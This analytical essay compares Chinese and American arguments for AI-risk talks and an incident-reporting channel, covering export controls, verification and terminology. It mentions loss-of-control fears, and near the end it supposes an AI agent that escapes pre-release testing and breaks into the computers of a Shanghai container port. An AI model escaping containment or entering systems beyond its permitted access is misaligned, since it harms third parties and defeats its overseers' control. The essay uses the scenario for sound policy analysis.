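Xiao's most obvious proposals are the weakest evidence that she influenced the agreement, because a match between a proposal and the agreement tells us more when it would have been unlikely without her. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose we think there is a 20 per cent chance that she influenced the agreement. If the governments had a 90 per cent chance of creating an incident channel with her influence and an 80 per cent chance without it, the fact that they created one raises our estimate only to about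 22 per cent. Now suppose the agreement had included her "negative lists", and that the chance of this was 20 per cent with her influence and 2 per cent without it. Our estimate would then rise to about 71 per cent.

Better evidence of Xiao's influence would be a Chinese negotiating draft with her distinctive wording, or a negotiator's account of where an idea came from. Jake Sullivan gave such an account of the nuclear agreement, though he described the bargaining more than the origin of the idea. It would also help to know that Chinese officials had opposed a proposal, heard Xiao's case for it, and changed their position before the Americans offered anything in return. No such evidence about Xiao is public. If the next round produces contact points in named agencies, her supporters will have a slightly better case, but only slightly, because any hotline would eventually need people assigned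 to answer it.

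## How Chinese and Western arguments for talks differ

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Xiao Qian both want a channel for AI incidents, and both expect their countries to keep competing. But Bessent thinks talks work because the United States is ahead, while Xiao thinks preoccupation with being ahead is a large part of the problem. Most Western arguments for talks come from Americans, who have to persuade policymakers in Washington who distrust China, and who appeal to national advantage more openly than Chinese proponents do.

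Western arguments for talks predate the current talks. In October 2023, Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison drew on the history of nuclear arms control to argue in the magazine Foreign Affairs that the United States and China should start discussing limits on AI early. Xi and Biden agreed to hold talks a month later.

### What American supporters argue

Jake Sullivan argued in a January 2026 essay that the rivalry itself is a reason to talk. As national security adviser, he had tried to keep the American lead so that AI would "work for us rather than against us", and he expected the competition to get fiercer. He therefore thought it would be "deeply irresponsible" for the two countries to race ahead without discussing the dangers. He valued Track II meetings but thought they could not replace talks between governments.

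Godek and Elmgren, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, propose a standing body for such talks in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. The two countries would use it to agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for reporting incidents, and review incidents afterwards. The model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They think the agreement shows that the two countries can keep a dialogue going if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow, and both sides benefit.

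The maritime agreement has a mixed record. Three years into the agreement, in 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. China cancelled the agreement's meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. This record is good evidence that a dialogue can survive a crisis, but it gives little reason to expect that the dialogue will be available during one.

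At an Asia Society event in July 2026, former US officials gave a more self-interested reason for talks. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, called dialogue a form of "self-preservation". She said it shows Americans where Chinese AI is going and what has succeeded or failed. She also asked how Washington could understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it", if it shut itself out. On this argument, talks are useful even without an agreement, so it gives Americans no particular reason to want one.

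Bessent's 10 November speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York was mostly about trade. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises long passages on tariffs, soybeans and coal. On AI, he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times, he also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences.

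MIRI wants much more than that, an international agreement to stop the development of superhuman AI. Its July 2026 memo presents Chinese statements as evidence that Beijing wants to coordinate. For example, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said at Davos in January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore.

The memo supports the claim that China is willing to talk, but not that it would agree to stop. Ding wanted rules that would turn AI into a source of riches, or "Ali Baba's treasure cave", and Premier Li Qiang asked for a global framework with broad consensus. MIRI chose the statements because they were promising, so they cannot show how strongly other officials would resist.

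Some of the contrast between Bessent and the Chinese scholars Xiao and Cai Cuihong reflects their rank, and would also appear between a minister and scholars from the same country. Bessent runs the American side of the talks, while Xiao and Cai can only advise the Chinese side. Xi is a better match for Bessent, and the IAPS researchers are a better match for Xiao.

### Why talk at all

Chinese proponents argue for talks on the grounds that catastrophe would strike both countries, that great powers have a duty to prevent it, and that accidents could start a war. Sullivan and Bessent accept versions of all three. Chinese and Western arguments differ more in what would make someone give up on the talks.

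Chu's reason for talks would disappear if Chinese delegates stopped revealing anything useful. The duty that CICIR describes would remain even if Washington refused every proposal, though China could hardly carry it out alone. The fear of accidental war is the most durable reason on either side. It would remain in both cases, because it grows when the two countries know less about each other.

Each country also doubts the other's reasons. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, report an American concern that China will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. They think the best protection is for both governments to perceive roughly equal danger, since neither could then demand concessions for joining. They find some signs that China perceives such danger, as its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security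 incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

### Who or what is the threat

The two sides list very similar dangers. Sullivan starts with terrorists, who might use AI for cyberattacks, new biological weapons, disinformation or drone strikes. He then adds military systems that start a conflict by mistake, automated trading that crashes a market and, in the longer term, a powerful AI system that pursues aims its makers never intended. Xiao's three categories of misuse, malfunctions and effects on society could cover all of these.

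Some Americans also start from loss of control, the danger that worries Zeng Yi most. Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent who served on the National Security Council staff, and Mark Beall, who worked on AI strategy at the Pentagon, visited Shanghai and Beijing to test ideas for a dialogue. In *Ahead of Beijing*, they treat loss of control as a "common cause" for the two countries.

Similar fears had been public in both countries for some time. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected statements by prominent experts and officials and found people on each side who worried about intelligence explosions and systems escaping control. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua had compared AI to nuclear technology and said it might have been best never to discover uranium. But they searched only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their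 findings show that these fears exist in both countries, but not how common they are.

They also found that China's concern about users seeking "illegal, unhealthy" information has no American equivalent. Under a 2024 Chinese standard, AI companies are to be careful with models that can deceive people or copy themselves, and to suspend a user who asks for such information three times in a row. An American negotiator could readily discuss the rule about models but would not want to help enforce the one about suspending users.

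The larger difference is that many American officials count China itself among the dangers. In June 2026 Bessent said the "biggest risk" for America on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Two days later Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest, according to an article reproduced by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*. Xiao blames American policy for damaging cooperation, but she does not call American progress in AI the main danger.

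This difference is substantive because it changes what "shared risk" can mean. If China's progress is the biggest risk, the two governments can share only smaller ones. An American official might then drop a joint measure as soon as it seemed to help a Chinese laboratory.

### Whether a lead makes talks safer

Bessent told CNBC in May 2026 that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to stay ahead, and that its lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The reasoning, familiar from other negotiations, is that the side that is behind wants rules and the leader can safely discuss them.

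Some evidence supports Bessent's explanation. Anthropic had released Mythos only a month earlier, and Elmgren and Koh found Chinese specialists in AI risk significantly concerned about it. An American advance seems to have increased Chinese interest in talks. But Mythos also appears to have changed the Trump administration's approach, and the United States was not behind any other country, so a powerful model can evidently alarm a country that isn't behind.

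Bessent's explanation also predicts that China will lose interest in talks as it catches up. According to Stanford's AI Index, Chinese models had nearly caught up in 2026, yet Beijing agreed to the incident channel that September. This is only weak evidence against his explanation, because Chinese officials may think the gap is larger than the index suggests.

Sullivan argues more modestly for both the lead and the talks, without saying that one produces the other. Cai holds nearly the opposite view to Bessent, that pursuing a lead can make both countries less secure. She partly disagrees with her own government, since Beijing also wants to lead in AI.

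A country that is ahead in AI can take more risks in negotiating because it loses less if the other side breaks an agreement. But the country that is behind will suspect that the agreement is meant to keep it behind. Chinese critics suspected this of Dario Amodei's plan for a slowdown. An American lead therefore probably makes talks easier to defend in Washington and harder to defend in Beijing.

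### Chips and rare earths

Bessent proposed the AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and the Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cai and Xiao do not insist on ending the controls either. Supporters in the two countries agree on the narrow point that talks can go ahead while the controls stay.

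Bessent argues that American export controls protect the lead that makes talks safe, while Xiao argues that new restrictions use up the goodwill that technical cooperation needs. Each side also tends to notice the other's restrictions first. To show how sharp the competition has become, Sullivan cites China's "extreme" export controls on rare earths, which chipmakers need. Xiao's September article criticises American sanctions and export controls but does not mention China's controls on rare earths.

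A suspicious Chinese official could point out that some of the Americans who want talks have also worked on export controls. Chu did so at the embassy, and IAPS has published a report on verifying chip exports. Their interest in safety can still be real, but this work will make Chinese delegates wonder whether their answers about a model's safety might later help someone decide which chips to restrict.

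### How much each side would have to check

Sullivan lists several reasons why AI is harder to control by treaty than nuclear weapons. The same model can both speed up research and help someone kill people, whereas a nuclear power station is fairly easy to tell apart from a warhead. Private companies build the technology, at least in the United States, so governments cannot negotiate over it by themselves. Experts also disagree about whether AI will take decades to spread through the economy or produce superintelligence within a few years.

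The IAPS researchers avoid most of this by proposing a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments, which would leave almost nothing to verify. A government could break its word only by staying silent about an incident, and the other government might notice the effects anyway.

The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* calls on the two governments to discuss how fast the most advanced AI should develop, and MIRI wants development to stop short of superhuman AI. Neither government would keep to limits on AI development without knowing what the other's companies were training. Cai rejects intrusive audits of Chinese models, and American companies would probably resist audits of their own just as hard.

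How much checking people want therefore depends more on what they hope to limit than on their nationality. Cai's view on checking is closer to that of the IAPS researchers than to that of Zeng, who supports a ban on superintelligence.

### Room for other countries

Elmgren and Koh want the channel to start with only China and the United States, because these two lead in AI and a small group has fewer competing agendas. Other countries could join later. Sullivan likewise calls the two "the world's only AI superpowers" and wants them to deal with each other directly.

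Chinese proponents of dialogue with the United States usually want other countries involved too. CICIR expects the two powers to lead the rest of the world towards global rules, Xue Lan wants the United Nations to give such rules legitimacy, and Cai rejects any arrangement that shuts other countries out. Many of the Chinese statements that MIRI collected also refer to the United Nations or to a global framework. MIRI can use them as evidence of Chinese support for a worldwide agreement, but they are weaker evidence that Beijing wants an agreement with Washington alone.

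Trump rejects that second stage, and did so again in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two governments can postpone this disagreement for now, because their officials can exchange telephone numbers without deciding whether other countries, such as Brazil, should have a vote. They would have to settle it if they wanted to ban a type of model, because a company could move to a third country.

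### Disagreement within each country

Americans who support talks disagree about how much to expect from them. ChinaTalk published a poll of people who had taken part in official US–China dialogues under Obama, Trump or Biden, and of people doing Track II work on AI safety. They rated twelve possible topics by how valuable and how feasible cooperation would be. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the veterans of official dialogues saw a better than even chance of productive talks on only two topics, one of which was nuclear risk.

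The veterans' pessimism deserves some weight, since they have watched such dialogues fail. Brookings warned in January 2024 that without common objectives the governments might create "another forum for ritual airing of grievances", and the Geneva talks that May came close to being one. But most of the veterans' experience is with subjects such as trade and human rights, where the two governments want different things, so it may be a poor guide to talks about accidents that neither wants.

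Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thinks even a shared interest in avoiding catastrophe may not be enough for the two countries to cooperate. She told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

Chinese proponents also disagree among themselves. Zeng wants to slow AI development, while Xue avoids the question. On this issue, Zeng and MIRI are closer to each other than to Bessent or Xue. Fu Ying defends open models, while Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have endorsed delaying the most dangerous ones. CICIR's argument depends on Washington's cooperation, but by July Xue expected little from Washington.

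### Two chains of reasons for one channel

The incident channel is the clearest case where supporters in both countries reach the same conclusion. The table lists the reasons each might give. The American column is based on Elmgren and Koh and ends with Bessent's views on the lead and chip controls. The Chinese column is based on Xiao's September article.

| Step | An American supporter | A Chinese proponent |
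|---|---|---|
| The danger | A model malfunctions, or thieves steal one, and the damage spreads to several countries. | An AI system gives a false warning or enters a foreign network by mistake, and the other country takes this for an attack. |
| Why it could get worse | American officials cannot quickly reach Chinese officials who understand the technology. | The two governments distrust each other and have little time, so one may retaliate. |
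| What is missing | The military telephone link needs 48 hours' notice, and Chinese officials have left past calls unanswered. | Companies and scientists have the knowledge, but governments have the authority to act. |
| Why a channel is acceptable | It is voluntary, carries only technical facts and gives neither side an advantage. | It can start with a few contact points and does not require trust. |
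| Conclusion | Set up the channel, and keep the technological lead and the chip controls. | Set up the channel, and avoid new sanctions just before talks. |

Chinese and Western reasons for talks overlap, and each side's main worry is a secondary worry for the other. On the Western side, Elmgren and Koh also fear that a government will misread an incident, and Bessent wants to prevent misunderstanding. Xiao wants the channel to carry warnings about newly found vulnerabilities, which would help against thieves and criminals.

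The difference in emphasis still affects what information the channel has to carry. People who mainly fear damage want to know how to stop it, while those who mainly fear retaliation also want to know whether the other government intended the damage.

### Where the chains would part

Suppose an AI agent escapes during pre-release testing at an American company and gets into the computers that run a container port near Shanghai. The cranes stop, the company tells the US government, and an American official has to decide what to send through the channel.

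Both chains support the first message, in which the official tells a Chinese counterpart which internet addresses the agent is using and how to lock it out. The port recovers sooner, and the Americans have given away very little.

The Chinese side then asks whether anyone in the American government was involved. By Xiao's reasoning, this is the most important question, because a wrong answer could lead to retaliation. But Elmgren and Koh do not want the channel to deal with intelligence or with who was responsible, and they would send clearly hostile acts by a state to other mechanisms. Nobody in Beijing knows yet whether this act was hostile, so Chinese officials would need some information about who was responsible to decide whether the case belongs in the channel.

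The most convincing evidence of an accident would be the agent's instructions and a record of what it did. But these could also reveal what an unreleased American model can do, so an official who wants to protect the American lead would hesitate to send them. The two governments could agree in advance to share a shorter list of facts, such as who ran the test, what it was for and when the agent escaped. An official could lie about these facts, but Beijing could at least check them against its own evidence.

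China would also have secrets to protect. A full damage report would show Washington how vulnerable the port is, and Chu has said openly that talks can help Americans learn about China's weaknesses. Chinese officials might therefore understate the damage, making it harder for the company's engineers to help.

If the US Commerce Department had announced new chip restrictions on the morning of the accident, an American supporter of talks would say that chips and accidents are separate matters and that Beijing should still answer a call from Washington. Xiao's argument also implies that Beijing should answer, because an accident is more dangerous when distrust is high. But China did not answer calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline in 1999, after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, or in 2001, after the collision near Hainan.

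Beijing might behave differently here, since the damaged port is its own and a call would help repair it. It would be more tempted to stay silent if a Chinese agent had escaped into an American port. Elmgren and Koh try to reduce that temptation by having civilian agencies run the channel and use it routinely between emergencies. That should help with nervous officials, but it cannot stop a leader who wants to show displeasure.

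They suggest that the US State Department could run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models for the government. China's Foreign Ministry could run the Chinese end with the internet regulator. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies that could contribute and finds that none clearly controls model evaluation, release decisions or risk talks with China. China has a similar problem, so a call could fail even if both governments wanted it to succeed.

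### Different words for the same thing, and the same word for different things

One way to tell whether two phrases differ in substance or only in wording is to ask whether an official would act on them differently. By this test, the American "super intelligence" and the Chinese "AI" differ only in wording, provided that both governments define an incident in the same way. The same is true of Bessent's wish to keep "human judgment firmly in command" and Xi's wish to keep AI "always under human control", which are equally vague.

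Chinese and American appeals to responsibility are also more alike than they sound. Sullivan writes that superpowers "bear responsibility" for managing the risks of powerful technologies, and Bessent spoke in New York of "the responsibilities of leadership". An American who dislikes Chinese official phrases could accept what Xi told Trump in September about ability and responsibility without changing any policy.

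"Community with a shared future for mankind" has a close Western equivalent only when it is used to argue for small measures. As an argument for the incident channel, it means much the same in practice as Kelly and Beall's "common cause", which is that both countries should warn each other. But when a Chinese diplomat uses the phrase to argue that all countries should write AI rules together at the United Nations, Trump's negotiators will refuse because they object to the proposal itself, however the phrase is translated.

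Both sides like the word "reciprocity" but use it differently. Bessent wanted a relationship built on "balance and reciprocity", and illustrated this with an early American consul's remark that trade with China was "in all cases equal". In Shenzhen, according to Xinhua, Xi described the relationship as one of "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Cai applies reciprocity to safety tests and wants neither country to design the other's inspection.

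This difference could cause problems in the next round of talks if the two sides exchange testing methods, as Bessent expects. American officials could fairly call the exchange reciprocal if they handed over a finished test and asked for a Chinese one in return. But Cai would want Chinese scientists to help design any test that both countries used to judge Chinese models.
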